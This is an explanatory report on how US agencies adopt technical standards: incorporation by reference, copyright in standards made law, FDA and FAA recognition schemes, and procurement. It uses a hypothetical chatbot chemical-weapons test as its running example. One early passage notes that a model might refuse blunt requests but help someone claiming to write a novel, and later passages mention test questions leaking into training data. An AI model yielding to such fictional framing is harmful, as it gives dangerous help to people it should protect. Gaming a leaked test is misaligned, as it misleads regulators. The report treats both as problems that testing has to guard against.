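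The agency also can't tell from the arithmetic how a model would respond to prompts the committee left out. For example, a model might refuse every blunt request but help somebody who claims to be writing a novel.

An agency could therefore accept the arithmetic quickly and examine the prompts, grading rules and confidence level almost as carefully as it would a limit. It could also ask the standards body for evidence that strengthens the method's empirical basis, such as how often independent graders agreed on the same answer or whether two laboratories got similar results from the same model. If graders often disagreed, it would be hard to call the method "primarily empirical", even if the document's title included "test method".

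### How often agencies use the exception

Agencies report few cases in which they chose a government-unique standard over a consensus one. Among the 23 agencies that reported for fiscal year 2024, Reczek counted two new cases, the button-battery labelling rule and a set of test conditions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). No agency withdrew an older government-unique standard, which left 83 in use. The total excludes the Department of Defense and NASA, which report by category through a different channel. Since both buy a lot of specialised equipment, the true total is probably much higher.

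The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accounts for a large share of the government-unique standards still in use. It reported 39 in fiscal 2025, none of them new.

One reason for the exception is that standards can become outdated. In 1973, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed a 1969 ANSI guide to radiation monitoring. According to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report*, the guide had never been revised and referred to obsolete practices. The commission withdrew its endorsement in 2011, after 38 years, and now relies on two of its own reports. An AI test could become obsolete in far less time than that.

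Reczek treats the agencies' reviews of their standards and their work with private bodies as signs that the Act is effective. The low numbers are weaker evidence than they look, though. According to NIST's form, agencies need not report a government-unique standard "where no similar VCS [voluntary consensus standard] exists". The count also leaves out private specifications that agencies chose over consensus standards. And Reczek gives no total for the consensus standards that agencies use, so nobody can calculate how often they decline one.

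The forms also contain mistakes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's report for 2024 gives its total as zero but then lists three items.

For AI, the important gap is that the official total leaves out tests agencies write where no consensus standard exists. An agency could write a dozen such tests for dangerous abilities without changing the total. Anyone who wanted to know how often agencies wrote their own AI tests would have to read the rules one by one.

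### Independent commissions

Section 12(d) applies to "all" agencies, with no exception for independent commissions, whose members are harder for the President to direct than department heads.

The Circular exempts commissions only if they have their own statutory rules on standards, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission does. When the Commission banned lead-cored candlewicks in 2003, it rejected a private standard because the standard would not adequately reduce the risk and few companies were likely to follow it. Its statutes set those tests for rejecting a standard, and they are harder to meet than OMB's definition of "impractical". A commission with such a statute would have less freedom than an ordinary department to reject a consensus standard for AI.

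In practice, the commissions take part in the system. The NRC applies the Circular through its own management directive, under which staff identify the standards they need, help develop them and endorse them. The FCC, which regulates communications, reports no government-unique standards and claims to have adopted consensus standards "in all cases", including the tests of whether a mobile phone works with hearing aids.

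The FTC, which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, takes no part in developing consensus standards. It does have a Standards Executive, as the Circular requires, and some of its consumer protection rules, such as the one on fuel ratings, incorporate consensus standards. OMB does not require an agency to help develop a standard before using it, so the FTC could still adopt a consensus test for chatbots. But it would have to judge the committee's work from the written record, because none of its staff would have watched the committee choose the test prompts.

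## How does a standard become part of a federal regulation?

An agency can give a standard the force of law by incorporating it by reference, which means citing it in a regulation instead of printing it. The agency's power to regulate must still come from its own statute. For example, an agency that Congress hasn't authorized to make AI companies test their models can't gain that power by citing a test standard. Incorporation by reference is authorized by 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), part of the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and generally can't enforce rules they failed to publish. Material incorporated by reference counts as published there if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation.

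The Director's procedure is in *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the official collection of federal rules.

### From proposed rule to final rule

Suppose an agency wants chatbot developers to run the chemical-weapons test, and a standards body has published a first edition of it.

The agency starts with a proposed rule. In the preamble, the explanation before the rule's text, it must summarise the standard and discuss how interested parties can get it, or what the agency did to make it available. If the preamble leaves this out, the Director returns the document. Otherwise the Director approves the proposal informally, and the agency doesn't yet have to file a request. Part 51 sets no minimum length for the summary, but a useful one would at least state how many questions the test has, who grades the answers and whether testers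 may try to get past the model's safeguards. OMB also wants the agency to explain how using the standard would further its regulatory objective.

The public then comments on the proposal. A toxicologist might persuade the agency that the grading rules are too lenient. The agency can't edit the standard, because the text belongs to the standards body, but it can leave out the grading rules and write its own into the regulation. If the body publishes a second edition at this stage, the agency would take a legal risk by substituting it, because the public hasn't had a chance to comment on the changes.

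The Director of the Federal Register gives formal approval at the final rule stage. At least 20 working days before the agency submits the rule for publication, it must send the Director a written request and a copy of the rule, and make sure the Office of the Federal Register has a copy of the standard. The office accepts requests only electronically, according to the June 2023 edition of its *IBR Handbook*, which includes a model letter. Once the agency has met all the requirements, the Director has 20 working days to answer.

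The Director checks whether the publication is eligible, whether the preamble and the wording of the rule meet the requirements, and whether the office has the request and the copy. The agency, not the Director, is responsible for judging whether the test works and whether the committee was balanced.

The wording has to be exact. The agency must use the words "incorporated by reference", give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, state that the standard is a requirement, and tell readers where to examine or obtain a copy. *What is the proper language of incorporation?*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of the Code, still listed these requirements in August 2026. A rule that told developers to "follow accepted industry tests" would not meet them.

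Printing the rule in the Federal Register doesn't count as the Director's approval. If an agency published the rule without that approval, a developer could argue that the standard was never legally published, so the developer was not bound by it.

### Which documents are eligible?

Published data, criteria, standards, specifications, techniques and similar material are eligible if the people affected can obtain and use them. The Director judges usability by how complete and easy to handle a document is and, as applicable, whether it is bound, numbered and organised. These criteria suit a printed manual better than an AI test, which might consist of software that its maintainers change every week. An agency would presumably have to choose one numbered version of the software and file it.

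Part 51 does not require a consensus process, so a protocol that one AI laboratory wrote and published is as eligible for incorporation by reference as an ISO standard. The NTTAA's preference for consensus standards applies earlier, when the agency chooses which document to use.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI because testers have good reason to hide questions that developers could train on, but the Director of the Federal Register can only approve published material that affected people can obtain. An agency could avoid this problem by incorporating a published procedure for writing questions and letting testers write new ones for each test. It would then have to make sure that different testers wrote equally hard questions.

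The Director assumes that an agency's own publications are inappropriate for incorporation. Otherwise, an agency could move much of its law into separate documents that few people would see. Under the eCFR's *General requirements*, each agency must also publish its own regulations in full. The Director can approve an agency's own publication if it meets the ordinary criteria and has "unique or highly unusual qualities". Part 51 also allows publications that the CFR's printing system can't reproduce.

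This presumption applies only when an agency wants to incorporate a document it produced. The Food and Drug Administration could therefore ask to incorporate a test that CAISI had published, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. It is less clear whether the presumption would apply if another part of the Commerce Department wanted to incorporate the test, because part 51 doesn't define "agency". If it did apply, the department could still print the test in the regulation, where anyone could read it for free.

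### Why only the approved edition binds

Under section 51.1(f), incorporation is limited to the edition that the Director approved. Later revisions have no effect on the regulation.

Part 51 gives no reason for excluding later editions of a standard, but the procedure suggests one. The public commented on a particular text, the agency defended that text, and the Office of the Federal Register holds a copy of it. If new editions took effect automatically, a private committee could change federal law by a vote, which would raise constitutional questions about delegating power to private bodies.

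Suppose the final rule on chatbots takes effect in December 2027 and incorporates the first edition of the chemical-weapons test, which has 200 fixed questions. In June 2028 the standards body publishes a second edition, which drops 100 of those questions and lets testers improvise. The agency reviews the standard in 2030 and amends its rule the following year. These dates are invented, but the legal position at each one is not:

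| Date | Event | Edition that binds developers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Final rule takes effect | First |
| June 2028 | Standards body publishes the second edition | First |
| 2030 | Agency reviews the standard and proposes an update | First |
| 2031 | Amended rule takes effect | Second |

In 2029, a developer could comply by running only the first edition, even if its model had seen all 200 questions in training. Running only the second edition would break the rule, even if it was the better test, because the developer would have skipped 100 questions that the law still required. To comply, a company whose customers wanted the newer test would have to run both.

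To switch to the second edition, the agency has to publish notice of the change, amend the CFR, make sure the Office of the Federal Register has a copy, and notify the office's Director in writing. The Director's decision should take about a month. Proposing the change, reading comments and writing the final rule would normally take much longer.

Under Section 5m of Circular A-119, agencies should review each incorporated standard every three to five years. For the chatbot rule, that means between late 2030 and late 2032. The agency should review the standard sooner if people supply adequate evidence of an urgent health or safety problem, a need to keep up with technology, or another compelling reason. OMB mentions that regulated companies can petition for an update. A company paying for two tests might well do so, but one that found the old test easy would have little reason to.

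For uncontroversial updates, OMB suggests a direct final rule, which an agency publishes without proposing it first and normally withdraws if it gets serious objections. The second edition of the chemical-weapons test would probably attract objections, because testers who can improvise will find more failures. The agency would then need a proposed rule limited to the standard, or a broader one if the new edition required reopening much of the regulation.

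OMB accepts that, after the review, an agency might keep the old edition because the new one would raise costs by more than its benefits justify. The agency should explain that choice in its final rule. If it adopts the new edition, it must normally give companies reasonable time to adapt before the change takes effect.

Other ways of recognising standards let agencies keep up more easily, but they don't make the standard's text part of a regulation in the same way.

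State and local law has the same lag. Philadelphia and other places adopted the 2018 International Building Code, a private model code that incorporates ten ASTM standards. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the court case *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) notes that ASTM has since updated nine of the ten. A builder there has to follow a chain of documents to learn which old editions apply, and then find them. AI standards could create similar chains if, for instance, the chemical-weapons test took its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989.

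### What does "reasonably available" mean?

Congress required incorporated material to be reasonably available to the people affected, but did not say how much it could cost or whether it had to be online. In February 2012, the Office of the Federal Register received a petition to change part 51. The office granted the petition only in part in its 2013 proposal. Its 2014 final rule required agencies to summarise the standard and discuss its availability in their preambles.

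The Office of the Federal Register declined to define "reasonably available" strictly because it wanted to keep some flexibility, according to ANSI's *Office of the Federal Register Issues Final Rule on Incorporation by Reference* (2014). OMB says the office had to balance availability against copyright law, trade obligations and agencies' power to regulate. As a result, agencies must explain how people can get a standard, but the rule sets no maximum price.

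The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, had already addressed the problem in Recommendation 2011-5, adopted in December 2011. Standards bodies, academics, public interest groups, regulators and companies took part in the discussions. ACUS (2014) called the office's rule a significant step towards carrying out the recommendation. OMB then based section 5f of the 2016 Circular on it, with some changes for clarity.

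Section 5f lists four factors for agencies to consider:

- whether the standards body will let people read the standard online for free during the comment period
- what it costs regulated companies and other interested parties to get the standard, including the total cost of all the incorporated material, and whether they can afford it
- how far people need access to achieve the agency's policy or to subject its programme to public scrutiny
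- whether the body can provide a summary that people without technical expertise would understand

An agency shouldn't reject a standard just because one of these is missing. If the standard is already free, the agency should help people find it, for example with a link. If it is copyrighted and not free, the agency should work with the standards body to make it easier to get, perhaps through a cheap edition.

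Suppose the chemical-weapons test costs $150 and relies on four other standards at the same price, for a total of $750. A company that spends millions training a model wouldn't notice the expense. A three-person firm that adapts somebody else's model might, and a toxicologist who only wants to check the questions might give up. The statute protects "the class of persons affected", which could mean only the companies that have to comply. OMB's wording is broader, covering "regulated and other interested parties", and the factor on public scrutiny would help the toxicologist.

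The first factor covers only the comment period, so a standard could be free to read as a proposal and cost money once it was law. Many standards bodies told OMB that they already offered free read-only access, although one commenter complained that their websites varied a lot. OMB responded that it had amended the text so that agencies would also consider how easy these websites are to use, but the section 5f list includes no such factor.

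### Who owns a standard that has become law?

Copyright normally protects a private standard, so its publisher can stop others from copying it. Judges have disagreed since 1980 about what happens to that protection once a government makes the standard law. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the dispute in August 2025.

The strongest ruling for free copying is *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International*, from 2002. Peter Veeck had posted two Texas towns' building codes on his non-commercial website, and the private body that wrote them told him to stop. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the codes entered the public domain when they became law, with six judges dissenting. The majority relied partly on older Supreme Court cases that deny copyright in official legal texts. It also reasoned that once the towns adopted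 the codes, their wording became a fact about what the law was, and copyright does not protect facts.

Other appeals courts had ruled the other way. The Ninth Circuit upheld the American Medical Association's copyright in a list of medical procedures and code numbers that the association had written and a federal agency had incorporated into its regulations for Medicare and Medicaid claims. The judges worried that standards bodies would stop writing standards if they lost their rights when a standard was adopted, and they noted that the association published the list anyway.

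In a case about a private guide to used-car values that state insurance law referred to, the Second Circuit said the government might have to compensate a copyright owner for taking private property if a legal reference ended the copyright. Other judges have answered that standards bodies lobby governments to adopt their work, so adoption does not take their property. That answer would be weaker if an agency incorporated an AI laboratory's protocol that the laboratory had never offered. No court appears to have decided a compensation claim of this kind.

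In 2020, the Supreme Court held in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* that judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties. Because the rule depends on who wrote the text, trial judges have since ruled that it doesn't cover privately written standards. Litigants now argue instead about fair use, which lets people copy protected works for certain purposes without permission.

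In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, several standards bodies sued a nonprofit that had posted thousands of standards online. The trial judge examined 217 of them and found fair use for 184, including every standard that the law had incorporated word for word. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2023. The judges thought free copies would probably reduce demand but found the evidence of lost sales inconclusive. They gave more weight to the nonprofit's educational purpose and the standards' legal force. Their ruling covers non-commercial posting of standards as the law incorporates them.

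The Third Circuit went further in a decision that the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* dates to 7 April 2026. UpCodes is a for-profit company that lets anyone with an account read building codes and standards for free, and sells extra features such as annotation and AI tools. ASTM asked the court to stop it from posting the ten standards in the 2018 building code while the lawsuit continued. The judges refused because they thought UpCodes was likely to win on fair use. They accepted that it could copy the standards whole, including the parts that aren't mandatory, because those parts can help readers understand the requirements.

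That ruling is preliminary, and the judges stressed that many questions remained open, including whether people who read an old edition for free would otherwise have bought the new one. The fixed-edition rule makes that question important, because the edition UpCodes can post is often one the standards body has already replaced. If an agency incorporated the first edition of the chemical-weapons test, a nonprofit could probably post it, but would have a much weaker fair-use argument for posting the second edition before the agency adopted it.

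Not every recent case has favoured people who post standards. When the National Fire Protection Association sued UpCodes, a trial judge declined to rule for UpCodes on fair use without a trial, partly because the parties disputed whether everything UpCodes had copied was law. The parties then settled. In the Fifth Circuit, *Veeck* still applies, and the court relied on it to reject a Canadian standards body's claim over its electrical code.

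Copyright doesn't protect what federal employees write as part of their jobs, so a test that CAISI staff wrote by themselves would be free to copy from the start. If a standards body built on a NIST draft, it could presumably claim copyright only in what it added.

### The arguments over money and access

Standards bodies say they need the revenue from their standards. ASTM funds its work by selling and licensing its standards, and many other bodies also rely on sales. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), in *IBR and Fair Use*, argue that the D.C. Circuit underestimated the economic damage in its 2023 ruling, and that the UpCodes ruling has made these copyrights hard to enforce even against commercial firms. Kupferschmid, of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told Congress that it should settle the matter because courts can't assess the wider policy effects.

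The evidence for this argument is weak. The Third Circuit judges complained that they had "no insight" into how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards that governments had incorporated. Free copies may do little harm if that share is small, but if it is large, ASTM would have to find the money elsewhere, and higher membership fees would make it harder for small firms and public interest groups to join the committees. The standards bodies have sales figures that could show how large the share is.

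Opponents argue that nobody should need a private organisation's permission to read the law. They also make a constitutional argument that due process requires people to have notice of their legal duties, and that people can't debate rules they can't read. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, adds that workers may be unable to check safety requirements and small businesses may struggle to find out what they have to do. It also claims that the volunteers and government employees who write standards don't want a copyright incentive. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the funding argument, because sales pay for the organisation rather than the volunteers.

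Free read-only access is a compromise that many standards bodies offer, but libraries have objected to it. Band (2026) presented their case to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Jonathan Band on Behalf of the Library Copyright Alliance*. A summary, *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act*, describes read-only access as a restrictive practice. For the chemical-weapons test, a developer's engineers would want to copy the grading rules into their own software, which a read-only page might not allow. The restriction would matter less to a citizen who wanted to know what the rule required.

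The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could end or reduce a standard's copyright when a regulation incorporates it, and have the government pay the standards body a set royalty. Taxpayers would then cover some of the cost, and everyone could copy the text.

### The Pro Codes Act

Since 2023, Congress has been considering the Pro Codes Act, a bill to settle part of the dispute. In July 2024, a version of it fell short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure in the House. Representatives Darrell Issa and Deborah Ross reintroduced it in June 2025. Four senators introduced the Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* on 19 March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026), and a House subcommittee held a hearing on 21 April.

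The 2025 House bill would let a standard keep its copyright after a government incorporated it, which would override *Veeck*. In return, the standards body would have to display all the incorporated parts free online within a reasonable time. It could make readers create an account and accept terms of use, and it wouldn't have to let them print or download anything. Anyone claiming that the body had lost its copyright would have to prove that it hadn't met the access requirement. PolicyRisk's *Pro Codes Act of 2026*, an unofficial bill tracker, describes similar terms in the Senate version, which would also require the text to be searchable.

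Standards bodies are divided over the bill. The National Fire Protection Association supports it, and already lets people read its standards online for free. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, opposes it. In its *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026), ASME and other opponents argue that the bill would weaken the copyright protection that pays for standards. EFF also opposes the bill, but because it thinks the bill would give private bodies too much control over the law.

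Even if the bill passed, it might not stop sites like UpCodes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the House version doesn't mention fair use, so people who post standards could still rely on the defence that worked in the D.C. Circuit. They could also raise constitutional objections, which no statute can remove.

PolicyRisk still listed the Senate bill as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026, and we know of no later vote. Both versions will lapse if Congress doesn't pass one before the current session ends in early January 2027. An agency that incorporated an AI standard in 2027 would then be subject to existing case law, which differs across the country.

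## What other ways do agencies have of recognising standards?

Incorporation by reference ties a rule to one approved edition, which is why the chatbot developers in the earlier example had to keep running an outdated test until 2031. Several agencies can accept a new edition more easily, most of them by keeping the standard optional and treating it as one acceptable way to meet a legal requirement.

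### Medical devices: recognition and declarations

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may be sold, and manufacturers normally have to support their applications with test data. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA recognises standards that manufacturers can use to reduce the test data they submit.

Anyone can ask FDA to recognise a standard. According to FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), a request should identify the standard and the kinds of device it suits, and give a scientific, technical or regulatory basis for recognising it. FDA then has 60 days to decide whether to recognise all, part or none of the standard, and it publishes its reasons. Manufacturers may rely on the standard as soon as FDA enters it in an online database. A formal notice in the Federal Register comes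 later. FDA usually publishes these notices at least twice a year, according to its page on the programme, *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*.

FDA considers standards from bodies whose process has the five attributes in Circular A-119. It lists ISO, IEEE and ASTM among the bodies that usually meet these criteria, and says that ANSI's *Essential Requirements* usually meet them too. But a request to recognise a standard doesn't have to include evidence about the process, so FDA presumably relies on what it already knows about the body.

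The statute requires only that the standard come from a "nationally or internationally recognized standard development organization". FDA added the five attributes in guidance, which doesn't bind the agency.

Partial recognition lets FDA accept only part of a standard. ISO 10993-1, for example, covers how to judge whether the materials in a device could harm the body. When FDA recognised the newest edition in May 2026, it left out a clause on estimating biological risk and a few words in another clause, according to the consultancy Freyr. An agency could treat the chemical-weapons test the same way and recognise the prompts and the sampling procedure but not the grading rules.

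To use a recognised standard, a manufacturer submits a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets the standard. Under FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), the device must meet every requirement that FDA has recognised, and the manufacturer must have finished the tests before it applies. The manufacturer may run the tests itself or pay a laboratory to run them. It doesn't have to send in the data, but it must keep them, and FDA can ask for them at any time.

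A manufacturer that departs from the recognised text can't submit a declaration. It can still cite the standard as part of its evidence, which FDA calls "general use", but it will usually have to supply more documentation. It can also ignore the standard and show that its device is safe another way. Lying in a declaration is illegal, and a device that doesn't fully meet the standard its maker declared is legally "adulterated".

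That penalty gives a self-declaration more weight than a company's blog post about its own tests. FDA still wanted more assurance, so it runs a voluntary scheme in which accreditation bodies check the competence of testing laboratories. FDA staff then have less reason to ask how a laboratory did its work.

A declaration is rarely enough to decide an application. FDA warns that a standard generally covers only part of what the agency needs to know, since a device may raise safety questions that no recognised standard addresses. Similarly, a chatbot that passed the chemical-weapons test could still be dangerous in other ways.

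### How FDA handles new editions

When a standards body publishes a new edition, FDA reviews the changes and decides whether to recognise it. It usually withdraws the old edition at the same time. It may allow a transition period during which manufacturers can declare conformity to either edition. FDA sets the length by weighing the harm to public health from a delay against how hard the change is for manufacturers, and it can skip the transition in an emergency. Devices already on the market keep their clearance or approval.

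If an agency had used this system for the chemical-weapons test, whose second edition came out in June 2028, somebody could have requested recognition that month and had an answer in August. A developer would then have needed to run only the second edition. But during any transition period, another developer could still have chosen the first edition, with the 100 questions that the standards body had since dropped. If those questions had appeared in models' training data, the agency would have had good reason to skip the transition.

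FDA's recent lists show that the time to recognition varies widely. ISO published a standard on masks for sleep apnoea in November 2025, and FDA recognised it on 19 February 2026, about three months later. ISO 10993-1, also from November 2025, took about six months to reach the database. Both were fast compared with amending a regulation. *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number: 066* (2026), which FDA published in August, included a standard for dental scalers that dates from December 1995 and had never been on the list. The 60-day limit starts only when somebody asks FDA to recognise a standard, and evidently nobody had done so for this one.

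### The AI documents on FDA's list

FDA has recognised at least two documents specifically about AI, both from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body for health technology. The earlier one, AAMI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to artificial intelligence* (2022), known as CR34971, explains how to apply the general standard for managing medical device risks to devices that use AI. An AAMI adviser told TechNation, a trade magazine, that it was the first AI-focused document FDA had recognised. A longer AAMI report, which Barbella (2023) describes as a descendant of CR34971, has replaced it as the main text. ANSI's web store now lists CR34971 as historical.

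The newer document is AAMI CR515, on cybersecurity threats to devices that use machine learning. FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number: 065* (2026), published on 19 February, added it to the list, and AAMI says FDA recognised it in full. The August 2026 list added no more AI documents. The law firm Epstein Becker Green downloaded FDA's database in September 2024 and concluded that the agency wasn't yet putting enough effort into standards for digital health and AI. Two years later, the list still includes little that deals with AI by name.

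Both documents are "consensus reports", a format that AAMI keeps apart from its standards. Its AI committee chose this format for CR515 because it considered the topic urgent, as AAMI (2026) explained in a press release. AAMI's *Consensus Report on Emerging Issues Process and Procedures* allows 13 to 16 weeks from proposal to publication. The steps are:

1. AAMI staff pick a task group, preferably of three to nine people, to write a draft of under ten pages.
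2. Staff also pick a review group with an "appropriate balance of interests". An existing committee can fill this role.
3. The review group has two to four weeks to comment, and the task group revises the draft.
4. The review group votes, while AAMI's Standards Board has a chance to object.

AAMI requires at least two-thirds of the review group to return a ballot and two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, to be in favour. In a group of 30, that means at least 20 ballots and, if nobody abstains, 14 approvals. This is stricter than ANSI's example, which needs only 16 ballots and 11 approvals.

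The rest of the process is weaker, with no public comment period. Staff choose who takes part, so outsiders can't insist on joining. The task group can put off technical problems that reviewers raise at the voting stage until the next version. Staff may also let the voting result in one interest category override the total. AAMI may offer appeals under its general rules, but the steps for consensus reports include only the Standards Board's chance to object.

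Such a document has a fair case for meeting Circular A-119's balance and consensus requirements, but its case on openness looks poor, since "meaningful opportunities to participate" are hard to find in a group that staff selected. Committee review helps somewhat. A small task force drafted CR34971, but according to TechNation, AAMI's full AI committee and British experts reviewed it. FDA's notice on CR515 gives only its title and number, with no assessment of the process. FDA may have relied on AAMI's standing or read the five attributes flexibly when it accepted a text that AAMI doesn't call a standard.

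The faster process also reduced quality. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser to device makers, told Arnett, the editor of a trade magazine, that CR515 contained valuable considerations but didn't make clear how they fit into the design controls that manufacturers already use, which leaves room for companies to interpret it differently. Henry thought this was partly due to the lower bar for approving consensus reports. Matt Williams of AAMI said there were no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a full standard, though AAMI's procedures require a review every one to two years.

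Henry also doubted that recognised standards are optional in practice. He had seen FDA copy passages from them into its letters about inadequate applications and into its inspection findings. If he is right, FDA reviewers sometimes use recognised standards to judge what a good application contains, and a manufacturer that takes another approach will have to explain why.

### Small aircraft: goals in the rule, methods outside it

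The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on standards even more heavily. Its rules for small aeroplanes, part 23 of its regulations, used to set many detailed design requirements. One was that the stall warning had to start at least 5 knots above the aeroplane's stalling speed. FAA rewrote the rules in December 2016, effective August 2017, to state goals instead. The aeroplane must have a "clear and distinctive" stall warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall, but the rule no longer gives the number of knots.

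A manufacturer must still show that its aeroplane meets each goal, using a "means of compliance" that FAA has accepted. Section 23.2010 allows consensus standards, but a manufacturer can also propose its own method by following the instructions in FAA (2017). FAA then judges whether the method would show that the aeroplane met the goal. Part 23 has no test for how a committee wrote a standard, although the general preference for consensus standards still applies to FAA.

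Much of the material FAA accepts comes from ASTM, whose standard F3264 indexes many other ASTM standards on subjects such as electrical systems. FAA can accept an edition by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, without amending part 23. FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020) describes the standards it accepted as "one means, but not the only means" of complying.

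FAA accepts some standards only with changes. Its *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards*, a table for the 2025 edition of F3264, lists changes that manufacturers must make when they use particular standards. For example, they must replace "should" with "must" throughout a guide to calculating aircraft electrical loads, because ASTM wrote the guide as advice and FAA needed something it could check.

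FAA accepted the 2021 edition in March 2022 and the 2023 edition in May 2024. It accepted the 2024 edition in May 2025, in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025). The table for the 2025 edition has an effective date of 18 November 2026. ASTM's numbering gives only the year of each edition, so the delay could be from about 2 months, if ASTM finished the 2021 edition at the end of 2021, to 23 months, if it finished the 2025 edition at the start of 2025. A delay close to 23 months would be slow for AI.

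An aeroplane project that uses a method FAA hasn't accepted before also becomes "Non-Basic", according to a list that FAA maintains. Other countries' regulators generally give such projects closer technical review when they consider FAA's approval. Most companies will therefore prefer the ASTM route, even though the law gives them a choice.

A similar AI rule might require that a chatbot give no meaningful help to a person trying to make a chemical weapon, and let each developer propose how to show this. One developer might use the consensus test, and another might hire chemists to spend a month trying to get such help from the model. The agency would have to decide whether each method was good enough, which would be hard because it would have little evidence comparable to the decades of flight tests and accident records that FAA can use. It might end up accepting whichever methods the companies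 already used.

### Consumer products: reliance and the toy standard

By statute, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. The commission applied this test when it rejected the candlewick standard.

When the commission starts work on a rule, it invites people to submit an existing standard or a plan to develop one. If it decides that a standard is good enough, it relies on that standard and ends the rulemaking. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that learns that its product doesn't meet it must tell the commission. The commission must monitor whether companies comply, but it doesn't formally approve new editions of the standard.

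The commission asks how the standard will affect injuries and whether enough companies will use it. A standard written by a perfectly balanced committee could still fail this test if manufacturers ignored it. For AI, the second question would be fairly easy to answer, because a few companies train the most capable models and the agency could ask each of them.

Toys work differently. In the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, Congress made ASTM F963, a voluntary toy standard, mandatory. It covers hazards such as small parts, magnets and toxic materials. Congress also arranged for updates:

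1. ASTM revises the standard and notifies the commission.
2. The commission has 90 days to object, and can do so only if it determines that the revision doesn't improve safety.
3. If the commission doesn't object, the revision becomes mandatory 180 days after ASTM's notice.

ASTM notified the commission of the 2023 edition in October of that year, and it became mandatory on 20 April 2024. Congress used nearly the same procedure for cots, high chairs and other durable products for infants.

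Under incorporation by reference, the old edition of a standard stays in force until the agency acts, but under the toy procedure the new edition takes over unless the agency acts. If an overworked agency does nothing for a year, its rule will be outdated under incorporation by reference but up to date under the toy procedure. Under the toy procedure, the second edition of the chemical-weapons test would have become mandatory in December 2028 rather than in 2031.

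The agency may also miss a bad revision. Ninety days is enough to review a new limit on magnets, but properly reviewing a rewritten AI test would mean running both editions on several models and comparing the results. And the commission can object only on safety grounds, so it couldn't reject a revision because a few companies had dominated the committee, unless it could show that the revised standard was no safer than the old one.

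### Health software: newer versions by choice

The Department of Health and Human Services runs a certification programme for software that stores patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and many doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in Medicare payments, so software companies have a strong reason to seek certification. The department's regulations incorporate particular versions of technical standards, mainly for exchanging records between systems.

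Those standards change faster than the regulations do, so the office responsible for the programme created the Standards Version Advancement Process in a 2020 rule. Under the rule as originally written, the office asks the public which newer versions it should approve, and it has generally published a list of approved versions about once a year. A developer can update its certified software to any version on the list. It must first tell its customers and its certification body, then show that the updated software conforms and works in real use.

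The version in the regulation stays in force as a minimum. A company can keep using it or, unlike the chatbot developer in 2029, update to a newer version without breaking the rule.

Approval through this process doesn't depend on who wrote the standard. The office has used the process to advance a standard it wrote itself, a list of the data that systems must be able to exchange.

The weakness is that companies don't have to adopt the new version. Slow adoption is mostly an inconvenience when the standard is a format for exchanging records, but with a safety test, the companies that stay on the old version could be the ones whose models would fail the new one.

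### Government purchasing

An agency that buys AI can write a standard into the contract without issuing a regulation. The contract binds only the supplier, so companies that don't sell to the government are unaffected. The NTTAA's preference for voluntary consensus standards applies here too, and OMB encourages agencies to cite the same version of a standard in procurement and regulation where feasible.

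The main White House requirement aimed specifically at language models comes from a July 2025 executive order, which tells agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truthfulness (including honesty about uncertainty) and ideological neutrality. OMB followed with a memorandum in December 2025. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) lists what agencies must collect from vendors: an acceptable use policy, system and data cards that describe the model and its data, resources for users, and a way for users to give feedback. OMB warned agencies not to demand sensitive technical details such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

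No consensus standard appears on that list. The list comes from a trade magazine's summary, so OMB may have named one elsewhere in the memorandum, but the listed items don't seem to need one. Two vendors could submit system cards that report completely different tests, and an agency would have trouble comparing them.

A standard for testing truthfulness could help with that. A standard for ideological neutrality would be harder to justify, because the people writing it would have to agree on which answers are neutral. OMB's advice that less objective standards need more scrutiny would fully apply to it.

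Federal guidance on privacy in AI has similar gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, convened experts who identified ten privacy challenges in using AI. According to Collins, the office found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight. The experts mentioned the lack of standardised performance metrics, and the office recommended that OMB issue more guidance on how to evaluate and audit models. OMB could write those metrics itself or wait for a standards body to do so.

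When a solicitation uses a government-unique standard, federal purchasing rules have included a provision that invites bidders to offer a consensus standard that meets the same need. The government has been rewriting those rules, so the provision may be removed. If it stays, an AI company could propose an ISO test in place of an agency's own.

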